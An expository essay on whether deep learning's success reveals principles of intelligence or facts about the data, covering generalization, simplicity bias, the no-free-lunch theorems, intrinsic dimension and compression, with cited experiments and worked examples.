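# Does deep learning's success reveal principles of intelligence, or only facts about the data?

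## The question and the background it needs

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, and it learns when a training procedure adjusts those numbers to fit examples. Deep networks have overtaken older methods at recognizing images and speech, translating languages and playing board games, and in 2026 they helped settle famous problems in mathematics.

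Researchers disagree about why deep neural networks work. Some think the networks embody principles that any intelligent system needs, above all building complex things from reusable parts and searching for short descriptions. Others think the networks succeed because images, sounds and text happen to have a structure that makes them easy to learn, and because text also records thinking that people have already done. The answer affects how much deep learning can contribute to a theory of intelligence, since a property of photographs may do little to explain minds that never deal with photographs.

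### Deep networks and generalization

A network that sorts photographs into categories receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Its first layer consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. Without some step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on, sometimes through hundreds of layers. The last layer produces one score per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score. The pattern of activity inside the network that stands for an input is called the network's representation of that input. Networks for images are often convolutional, meaning that a first-layer unit takes in only a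 small patch, perhaps three pixels by three, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image.

The weights start out random. During training the program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. Calculus then gives the gradient, which states for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

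new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Repeating this step over many batches is called stochastic gradient descent. Language models are trained the same way on text, where the "label" for a passage is the word or word fragment that comes next.

A low loss on the training examples doesn't show that a model will do well on new inputs. A lookup table that stored every training image with its label would have zero training loss but couldn't label a new image. Generalization means doing well on inputs that were not in the training data, and researchers measure it on a test set that they keep out of training. Infinitely many functions agree on the training examples but disagree elsewhere, so a learner that generalizes must settle on a good one. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some answers over others that fit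 the training data equally well. The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples the learner needs to reach a set accuracy on it.

### Kolmogorov complexity and description length

Simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards functions with short descriptions, is a candidate that recurs throughout the debate. The standard way to make "short" exact is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million bits that runs 010101... has a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print "01" half a million times. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a million can have a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes the complexity of any string by at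 most a fixed constant.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so practical work uses description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data given the model. Suppose a bent coin lands tails 90% of the time, and someone records a million tosses. Stating the 90% takes a few bits, and a code designed for that proportion can then record the tosses in about 469,000 bits, less than half the original length. A model that lists every outcome, the counterpart of the lookup table, leaves nothing more to state about the data, but the model itself takes a million bits to state.

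### What needs explaining

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2020) lists speech recognition, photo captioning and translation among the field's achievements. By 2021, the best networks correctly labelled 88.55% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, according to figures gathered in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021).

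Mathematics followed in 2026. In September the AI company OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The abilities of such models are still uneven, but any account of deep learning now has to explain how they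 can produce new mathematics as well as classify photographs.

Older theory gave little reason to expect deep learning's success. Sejnowski recalls that the networks of the 1980s, tiny by later standards, already had orders of magnitude more parameters than traditional statistical models. They generalized from the small training sets available, although the known statistical bounds implied that they should not have. Gradient descent also worked better than expected. It rarely got stuck in a poor valley, even though it only steps downhill and the loss of a deep network is a landscape with many hills and valleys.

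A third difficulty is the number of examples needed. The data or parameters needed to learn a generic function, one about which the learner can assume almost nothing, grow exponentially with the number of input variables. This is called the curse of dimensionality. In the simplest case, given by Pope and colleagues, measuring a function only at the corners of a d-dimensional cube takes 2^d measurements. If P examples are scattered over a space of d dimensions, the typical distance from one example to the next shrinks only as P^(−1/d). Ten million examples along a line of length one leave gaps of about a ten-millionth. In 50 dimensions, the same ten million leave gaps of about 0.7. Every new input is then far from everything in the training set, so a learner that relies on nearby examples has none to use.

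An ImageNet picture has 150,528 input numbers, but natural pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel patterns. A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe that part. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) put it near 50 for ImageNet. They compare the dataset's roughly 10^7 images with the e^50 or so that a generic task would require. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10^21 (the paper rounds it down to 10^20), ImageNet is too small by a factor of about 500 trillion. The paper concludes that "learnable tasks are not generic, but highly structured".

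The size of the gap is less certain than it looks. The figure of 50 goes back to Pope and colleagues, whose estimates for ImageNet, derived from the distances between neighbouring images, range from 26 to 43. Even e^26 is about 2 × 10^11, or 20,000 times the size of the dataset. But the base of the exponential depends on how finely one has to sample each direction. With two points per direction instead of e, the lowest estimate gives 2^26, or about 67 million, which is only seven times the size of the dataset. At 43 dimensions, the shortfall is enormous with either base.

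Low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of examples needed, but not by enough. Pope and colleagues trained networks on artificial images whose intrinsic dimension they could set. Images of higher intrinsic dimension took more examples to learn, while enlarging the images made almost no difference. The other classic remedy is smoothness, since a target function that changes gently takes fewer examples to learn. For such functions, the sample complexity depends on the ratio of the intrinsic dimension to the number of derivatives that stay bounded. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that with dimensions in the dozens, the function would have to be implausibly smooth. They add that much simpler learning methods can also exploit both properties, so neither property explains why deep networks outperform those methods. The data must therefore have some further structure that deep networks can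 use. These arguments don't settle whether the credit belongs to that structure or to the networks' ability to use it.

### Three answers

One answer is that deep learning's success reveals a principle of intelligence. Such a principle is a property necessary, or very helpful, for any system with limited data and computation to do well across many environments. If hierarchical composition is one, brains, future machines and any minds elsewhere should have it too, whatever they are made of.

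A rival answer is that deep learning's success reveals a fact about the data. Such a fact is a regularity in the training data, or in the world they came from, that could have been different. For example, if photographs had been as patternless as television static, no network would have learned anything from them.

The remaining answer is match, the view that success comes from the fit between a learner's bias and the structure of its data, not from either alone. The no-free-lunch theorems give this view some initial support, because they show that no learner beats any other on average over all possible problems. But the view is also easy to claim, since every successful learner fits its data in some way. Match explains something only when its defenders say which bias fits which structure, and how one could tell if it did not.

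### One finding, three readings

The three answers are hard to separate in practice because the same observation can usually support all of them. Edge detectors are an example. When researchers train networks on photographs, the first layer learns much the same filters each time. Some respond to blobs of colour, and others resemble Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at a particular angle. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that these filters appear more or less regardless of the task and of which natural images are used.

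Chowers and Weiss (2022) quantified this regularity in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* They measured how strongly the first layer of a convolutional network responds to each spatial frequency, from broad gradients of light to fine detail, and called the result the energy profile. The profile peaks at intermediate frequencies. The correlation between profiles was 0.97 to 0.99 for networks trained from different random starting weights, and 0.80 to 0.92 for two network designs. The correlation between a trained network's profile and that of its starting weights was near zero.

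A defender of principles can point out that theorists of biological vision predicted something like this. Because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, they reasoned from first principles that an efficient visual system should begin by removing the redundancy. The ideal form of this operation, whitening, reduces the frequencies at which images vary most and amplifies the rest. Experimenters have observed it in several biological systems. Chowers and Weiss found that networks do it approximately, though their training does not explicitly require it. The correlation between points ten pixels apart fell from above 0.5 in the raw image to around 0.2 in the first layer's output.

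The same paper also contains evidence for the other side. Chowers and Weiss trained networks on images with random labels, so the networks could only memorize. Their energy profiles were nearly the same as those of networks trained on true labels, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. Since the profile does not depend on the task of recognizing objects, it seems to come from the statistics of the images. Similarly, *Convergent Learning* (2015) attributes the stronger responses of low-frequency filters to natural images having more energy in coarse variation than in fine detail.

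Match gets its support from the mathematics. For a simplified network with two layers and no nonlinear step, Chowers and Weiss derived the profile after t steps of gradient descent. Leaving out constants, and a term that vanishes for small starting weights, the sensitivity to component i of the image patches is

e_i ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t) / λ_i

where λ_i measures how much the patches vary along that component. Early in training this is roughly proportional to λ_i, so the filters favour whatever varies most, which in photographs is coarse structure. After very many steps it approaches 1/λ_i, which is whitening. The photographs supply λ_i, and the learner supplies η and t. Neither fixes the profile alone, and the formula also fits the profiles of standard networks closely.

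One further result counts against the strong form of the principle reading. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the rest. Accuracy on deep networks barely changed, because the later layers compensated. So these networks did not need the filters they reliably learn, and a training method other than gradient descent might never have found them. One can still argue that such filters are useful when a system is short of units or energy, as an eye is, but that claim is weaker and needs its own evidence. The energy profile also records only frequency, not the shape of individual filters, so a bank of edge detectors and a scrambled mixture of the same filters would have identical profiles. The theory therefore accounts for the preferred frequencies better than for the edges.

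Changing the images or the learner would separate the readings. If the data are responsible, different images should produce different filters in any learner. If the fit is responsible, a different learner should also produce different filters from the same images. A principle should hold under both changes, at least in the general form "remove redundancy", even where the filters no longer detect edges.

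### Scope, and what "the data" means

Much of the disagreement is about the scope of claims, meaning the range of data for which they hold. Four scopes are enough for most purposes: one dataset, one domain, the physical world, and everything efficiently computable. The claim that ImageNet has an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43 is about one dataset; the same method gives 7 to 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The claim that first-layer filters detect edges is about one domain, natural images. The claim that nearby things generally affect each other more than distant ones is about the physical world. The widest claims are about every function that some algorithm can compute in a feasible number of steps, which usually means a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input.

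Evidence from a narrow range of data does not automatically support a claim about a wider one. If researchers have tested a supposed principle only on photographs, it is, for now, a fact about photographs. But the wider the range of data a bias suits, the more its fit to the data resembles a principle. If a bias suits the data from nearly every environment a system could meet, any system would benefit from having it, and the two answers differ mainly in emphasis.

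"The data" is also ambiguous, which causes confusion. It can mean a particular dataset, including accidents of how it was made, such as who took the pictures, what they put in the middle of the frame and which categories the labellers used. It can mean the physical world that the data record, in which solid objects have outlines and surfaces reflect light evenly. Or it can mean what people have produced, such as books, programs, labels and proofs. Networks learn edge filters from many collections of photographs, so the cause is more likely to be the physical world, or at least the way cameras capture it, than an accident of one dataset.

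The human record is the obvious place to look for an explanation of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude learned from text, and Alpöge's 17 million lines build directly on Mathlib, a library in which mathematicians have written out a large body of known results in Lean. Crediting the data here means saying that people had already done much of the thinking. This is very different from saying that the physical world is simple, and it is incomplete as a theory of intelligence because it doesn't explain how people came to think that way. The record also can't be the whole explanation, since it didn't contain the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain "the new ideas in this proof". How far the human record can explain the proof depends partly on how much of it is new and how much recombines known parts on a scale no person could manage.

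## Why learning needs assumptions, and whether networks assume simplicity

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems go back to the 1990s, when David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, gave a mathematical form to the old problem of how examples can justify conclusions about unseen cases, known as the problem of induction. If a task has a finite number of possible inputs, and every way of labelling them is equally likely to be the true one, then every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set. With two possible labels, that error is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

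Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smells bad or doesn't, so three bits describe it and there are eight possible bowls. Someone has tried six of them, found none tasty, and must predict the other two, 110 and 111. Suppose their rule predicts that 110 is not tasty and that 111 is. Four possibilities remain:

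| Truth about 110 | Truth about 111 | Correct predictions out of two |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| not tasty | tasty | 2 |
| tasty | not tasty | 0 |
| tasty | tasty | 1 |

The rule averages one correct prediction out of two. Any other pair of predictions would give the same counts in a different order, and the labels of the first six bowls make no difference. Every rule therefore gets half its predictions right on average over all 256 possible labellings. Cross-validation, the standard practice of picking the model that does best on held-out data, has the same average accuracy as "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst.

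Kolmogorov complexity gives another way to see why nothing can work under these conditions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, start from the fact that any classifier can serve as a compression scheme. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability q, a suitable code needs about log₂(1/q) bits to record that label, so a good classifier makes the labels cheap to write down. But n random labels from C classes are almost certainly as incompressible as coin tosses, and need close to n log₂ C bits. Whatever a classifier saves on the labels, its own description must cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

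average loss ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

Here ln C is the loss from blind guessing, K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity, and c is a constant. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can reduce the loss by only about 1% compared with blind guessing.

Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on photographs and on tables of data, then used the compressed networks to calculate a description length for the labels. For the photographs and most of the tables, it was well below n log₂ C, the number of bits needed to list n labels from C classes without compression. Random labels would be very unlikely to compress this well.

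These results show that the learner alone can't explain deep learning's success, because any advantage it has on some labellings comes with an equal disadvantage on others. The data alone can't explain it either, because many functions fit the training images equally well, including one that agrees with a good network on all of them and disagrees with it on every new photograph.

So match is correct in at least a weak sense. The theorems still leave room for a principle, because nearly all the labellings that occur in practice may share some feature that a single bias can exploit. Goldblum and colleagues think they do, and that the feature is low complexity. They also reject the common inference that a person must pick a learner for each new problem. If a program instead chose among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-out examples, there would be a more than 99% probability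 that the chosen model's error rate on fresh data was less than 3.4 percentage points above its rate on those examples.

### An average over all possible worlds

The original theorem's relevance to this world depends on its uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that weighting all labellings equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, however many bowls someone has tasted, a guess about the next one has only a fifty-fifty chance of being right, so it is unsurprising that all algorithms are equally good.

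Wolpert replied that anyone who believes the real distribution of problems is more favorable owes a formal justification for that belief. One can also average over all possible distributions of problems, and again no algorithm does better than the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that this higher-level average needs justification as much as the lower one did, and that Wolpert justified neither. They doubt that it even makes sense to say that the universe draws learning problems from an objective distribution. In their view, whoever asserts that all algorithms are equivalent bears the burden of proof.

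This reply seems right, but a weaker theorem still holds, and its proof doesn't require averaging. For every algorithm that draws a conclusion from data alone, there is some situation in which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. This is enough to show that every such algorithm has an inductive bias, and that the bias makes it fail in at least one situation.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take as input both data and a model, an explicit set of candidate hypotheses that the user finds reasonable for the case at hand. Learning theory can then show that the method does nearly as well as the model allows, without assuming that the universe is generally favorable to learning. Deep learning fits this account awkwardly, because the architecture the user chooses can express so many functions that choosing it hardly states an assumption. Whatever assumption makes learning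 succeed must lie mostly in how training selects one of those functions.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Classical learning theory looked for the assumption in the set of functions. It centers on the set's capacity, which measures how flexibly its functions can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and the training set is large enough, every function in the set has nearly the same error on new data as on the training data. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe this theorem as a proven form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The theorem gives a reason to choose a simple set of functions, meaning one with low capacity.

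In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that this could not explain deep networks. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on a copy in which every label was random. One of them, a convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights, matched every training label in both cases. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about what guessing would give, after training on the random ones. The training settings were the same, and learning the random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.20% of about a million labels drawn at random from 1,000 categories.

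The network had the same capacity in both runs, so capacity can't explain why it generalized in only one. A guarantee that depends only on capacity must also hold for the random labels, so it can't guarantee better than chance accuracy in either run. Zhang and colleagues also tested explicit regularization, such as penalizing large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images. These techniques raised test accuracy with the true labels to 89% at most, but the network generalized well without them.

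The same experiments show how much the architecture matters. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives the whole output of the previous layer, had slightly more weights than the convolutional one and also fit both sets of labels perfectly. But when trained on the true labels, it classified only 52.39% of the test images correctly.

Many researchers took the random-label result as a sign that deep networks break the rules of statistics. Zhang and colleagues had themselves noticed that simpler methods could generalize without regularization, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes this much further. He shows that a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than modern deep learning, reproduces the CIFAR-10 findings: it fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalizes reasonably well. Even a polynomial can behave this way. Wilson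 fits curves with powers of x up to the 150th, and penalizes the coefficient w_j of each power j more heavily as j grows:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j², with γ > 1

If the points lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty uses almost nothing beyond the first power. The curve can still pass through every point when the points are pure noise, but it incurs a larger penalty for using the high powers. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because it ranks the possible solutions without excluding any. A smaller version with powers up to the 15th matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of the same order, at every training-set size and on targets of differing complexity. Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Older generalization bounds, which weight functions by how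 probable they were before the data were seen, already cover such cases.

On this reading, deep learning did not reveal that models can generalize despite enormous capacity. Flexibility combined with a soft preference for simple solutions may well be a principle of intelligence, but the polynomial is equally good evidence for it. Wilson does think deep networks are distinctive in other ways, such as learning their own representations and succeeding on an unusually wide range of tasks. The analogy is also incomplete, because Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference into its loss by hand, whereas Zhang's networks generalized even with no penalty in theirs. If they have a similar preference, it must come from somewhere else.

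### Functions drawn at random

One possible source of a bias towards simple functions is how weights determine functions. Many settings of the weights can give the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, asked what share of the space of weights each function occupies. This share equals the probability P(f) that random weights produce the function f. A function with a large share should also be easier to find by training.

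There is a reason to expect the large shares to go to simple functions. A short program can describe the map from weights to functions, since a network's architecture takes only a few lines of code. Given the map, one can work out every function's probability and assign short codewords to the probable ones. An efficient code of this sort gives f a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The map and the codeword together specify f, so f's Kolmogorov complexity can exceed log₂(1/P(f)) by only a constant. Hence a function with a large share must be simple. The version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use is

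P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is now a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. This is only a ceiling. It stops complicated functions from being very probable, but it doesn't make simple ones probable, and a map that gave every function an equal share would satisfy it too. Whether networks are biased at all is a matter for experiment.

The experiment used a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(r ln 2^128), or one in 89 for the most common. If all functions were equally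 likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure borrowed from file compression. If the 1/r law also holds for the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, because 10 billion samples can directly show only the top ten or so of those orders.

Once trained, such networks made more errors on new inputs when the target function was more complex, and they failed to generalize on random targets. But the study could show only a correlation. Common networks always have a bias toward simplicity, so some other property might have caused the good results on simple targets.

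Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the bias toward simplicity. Instead of the usual ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, they used tanh units, which pass each sum through a smooth S-shaped curve. A tanh network produces complicated functions more often when its random weights are drawn from a wider range, set by the weight scale. The team trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the test half. Networks with a weight scale of 1 generalized well on simple targets. Those with a scale of 8 did significantly worse on the same targets and typically settled on functions more complicated than the true one.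 Both did badly on very complex targets.

The difference depends on whether the probability of each function falls as fast with complexity as the number of functions grows. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each one shrinks as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 120. Networks with a weight scale of 1 come close to this balance. If the probability shrinks only as 2^(−0.8K), a function of complexity 120 is 2^80 times less probable than one of complexity 20, but there are 2^100 times as many of them. The network is then 2^20, or about a million, times more likely to produce a function of complexity 120. In the networks with a scale of 8, the simplest functions were still some 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this did not offset the far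 greater number of complicated functions.

Gradient descent seems to play a smaller part in this. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of making no mistakes on m training examples. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this chance by the probability that an untrained network produces that function. The result, which depends only on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the data, closely predicted the complexity of the functions that training found.

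Mingard and colleagues changed the learner and the data separately. Performance fell both times, as expected if networks have a bias towards simplicity that matches simple targets. In networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a larger weight scale again increased the error. Corrupting a quarter or a half of the digits' labels narrowed the gap between the networks. These tests were small, and they were meant to help explain why networks generalize at all, rather than why some do so much better than others. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that training introduces.

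### Tables of data and strings of digits

A convolutional network also has a more specific bias, because it is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a filter useful in one part of an image is useful everywhere. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether such networks also have a more general bias by using data to which those assumptions don't apply. They took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting "images". The network generalized well even though adjacent pixels were unrelated, and the researchers could account for nearly all of its accuracy by how far the trained network could be compressed. So part of the bias carries over to other domains, although this result doesn't show that the network learns from tables as well as other methods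 do.

They also tested language models on sequences of whole numbers generated by short formulas, which were built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and larger versions favored simpler sequences more strongly. This is only weak evidence about what networks are like before training, because GPT-3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text.

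Goldblum and colleagues used GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights to generate strings of ten binary symbols. They defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition, so a run of ten zeros has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained model generated simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones. It also predicted the next symbol of simple strings better than chance, although Wolpert's theorem requires its average over all 1,024 strings to be exactly one half. GPT-2 models trained on text showed a stronger bias toward simple strings, which suggests that the preference comes partly from the architecture and that the data add to it.

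Strings of ten symbols are a modest test, and repetition is only one kind of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limit. A transformer, the architecture behind GPT models, performs a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot implement many short programs that would generalize well.

### How design choices set the bias

Neural networks are not inherently biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, evaluated them over a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. Their measures included the share of high frequencies and how well the outputs compressed. Virtually all ReLU networks produced simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or the weights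 larger.

Other components also affect the bias. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, push it strongly towards simplicity. Layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network, removes the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals, as the attention layers of transformers do, raises complexity. The number of units in each layer makes no difference. In untrained GPT-2 models, replacing the usual units with tanh or sine units made the generated sequences more complex, and ReLU units made them simpler.

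Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, the function it computes looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but it is useless in practice, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. Chiang and colleagues had found that randomly sampled networks generalize well so long as they fit the training data. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this with a different loss function but not with the unbiased network, which suggests that the good solutions come from the architecture.

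If the bias depends on design, why do so many popular designs share it? Teney and colleagues answer that researchers spent decades trying out components and kept those that worked on real data. Such a search would build information about the data into the architecture, even though no one stated it as an assumption. Finding the same bias in many successful architectures is therefore weaker evidence for the principle reading if people selected all of them on similar problems, many of them in vision. Still, the search might have settled on this bias because it is useful almost everywhere. We can find out by looking at problems that didn't guide the search.

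### Tasks where the bias hurts

In a later study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) represented the unit's response curve by about 50 adjustable points and searched for the curve that made a network generalize best on a given task. For classifying small images, the search yielded little improvement. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a slightly smoother curve, very close to one that researchers already use widely.

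On other tasks the standard units were clearly worse. When networks with ReLU units had to give the class of an image as a number on a scale instead of choosing among ten categories, they lost accuracy, and the learned curves recovered some of it by producing more complicated functions. The images and classes were the same as before, so how well a bias fits depends on how the task is posed as well as on the world the data come from.

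On 16 tables of data, plain networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits the data at sharp thresholds. Networks with learned curves closed the gap. Accuracy peaked at low complexity for some tables and at high complexity for others. This qualifies what Goldblum and colleagues found with their tables. A general bias towards simplicity is enough to learn from such data, but it often isn't the best bias.

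The largest gains came in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Networks with learned curves mastered modular addition about ten times faster than ReLU networks. A single curve tuned jointly on 22 arithmetic tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU. Similarly, the 2024 study found that ReLU networks could memorize the training examples of a rapidly alternating modular task but failed on new ones, while networks biased towards higher frequencies could succeed.

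Modular addition is an exception. It is simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because a very short program computes it, but its output drops back to zero each time the sum reaches the modulus, and the ReLU bias favours functions that change gently. "Networks favour simple functions" therefore combines at least two claims. The evidence that standard networks favour smooth, low-frequency functions is strong. A general preference for short programs would be a better candidate for a principle of intelligence, but these networks have it only to the extent that the two kinds of simplicity coincide, as they apparently do on images. Teney and colleagues still regard the usual bias as very effective on average, and they used simple networks and mostly small datasets, so larger architectures may already correct some of its faults.

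A preference for simplicity can also pick out the wrong pattern when the data contain several. Teney and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that problems like vision are unlikely to have trivial solutions, because evolution took millions of years to solve them and engineers struggled with them for decades. A very simple model that seems to work on such a problem is therefore suspect.

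### Whether simple means correct

Even if standard networks favour simple functions, it doesn't follow that they will generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations leave out this step. Classical theorems show that when a set of functions is simple, training error is a reliable guide to error on new data, whichever function is true. The new explanations rely instead on Occam's razor and the simplicity of the individual function that training finds, meaning that its weights are small or its description is short. The philosophers think that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with generalization, and that the familiar word "simplicity" makes this gap easy to miss.

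A defender could point to the bounds that Wilson uses, which do apply to individual functions and are tighter for functions with shorter descriptions. But Wilson notes that the bounds can be evaluated with any prior weighting of functions. A weighting that favoured complicated functions would give an equally valid theorem. Favouring short descriptions is useful because functions with short descriptions fit real data, which is a fact about the data.

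Valle Pérez and colleagues state this assumption openly, saying they expect real-world functions to have structure and therefore low complexity. The Boolean experiments support the claim that networks with a simplicity bias generalize if the target is simple. They can't show that natural targets are simple, because the experimenters chose the targets. The results on compressing labels come closer. They show that the labels are far from random, but not that the simplest function consistent with the training data is usually the right one.

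Mingard and colleagues reverse the inference. They suggest that because networks have a known bias and succeed across much of science, their success may reveal something deep about the structure of nature. But the same success can't also prove that the bias explains it. Avoiding a circular argument requires a measure of how simple natural tasks are that doesn't depend on networks being able to learn them.

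## Compression as an account of intelligence

Description length measures simplicity in a way that doesn't depend on whether a network can learn the task, since anyone can count the bits in a description. Some researchers go further and think that intelligence consists of finding short descriptions, and that deep networks succeed because training turns them into good compressors. If they are right, compression is a principle of intelligence that should hold for any mind in any environment with regularities.

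### Three meanings of compression

"Compression" can mean encoding the data in fewer bits without losing any information, as a zip file does. It can mean shortening the model, so that the function a network has learned takes few bits to state. Or it can mean discarding detail inside the network, so that the representation of a photograph keeps, for example, the breed of the dog but loses the positions of the blades of grass.

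Compression can mean coding data in few bits, discarding detail from the input, or having a short description, and a system can do any of these without the others. A language model with 70 billion weights codes English text in very few bits per letter, but its weights fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A lookup table that maps each training image to its label discards everything about the image except the label, but it is as long as the list of images. A model that calls every image a dog takes a few bits to state, but it is useless for coding the labels.

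Writers on compression often shift between meanings of the term without saying so. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that research on compressing weights developed separately from research on compressing representations. Nobody had made clear whether the two concern the same property or different properties that share a name.

### Why prediction and coding are equivalent

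The case for compression as intelligence starts with an exact theorem about coding data. As with a classifier's labels, recording a symbol takes −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p. Suppose a model predicts a text one letter at a time, and it gave the four letters that come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Recording them takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits. A model that always gave all 26 letters the same probability would need 4.7 bits per letter, or 18.8 bits in all.

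Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, encodes a text in almost exactly this many bits. It divides the line from 0 to 1 among all the possible texts in proportion to their probabilities. The four letters together have a probability of 1/128, so they get a stretch 1/128 long, and picking out a stretch of that length takes about seven bits. A receiver who runs the same model can divide the line the same way and read off the letters.

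Conversely, every compressor is implicitly a predictor. In any code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the codeword lengths ℓ satisfy Kraft's inequality, which says that the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all codewords is at most 1, so 2^(−ℓ) behaves like a probability. If adding "cat" to a file lengthens the compressed version by three bits and adding "cab" lengthens it by nine, the compressor in effect gives "cat" 64 times the probability of "cab".

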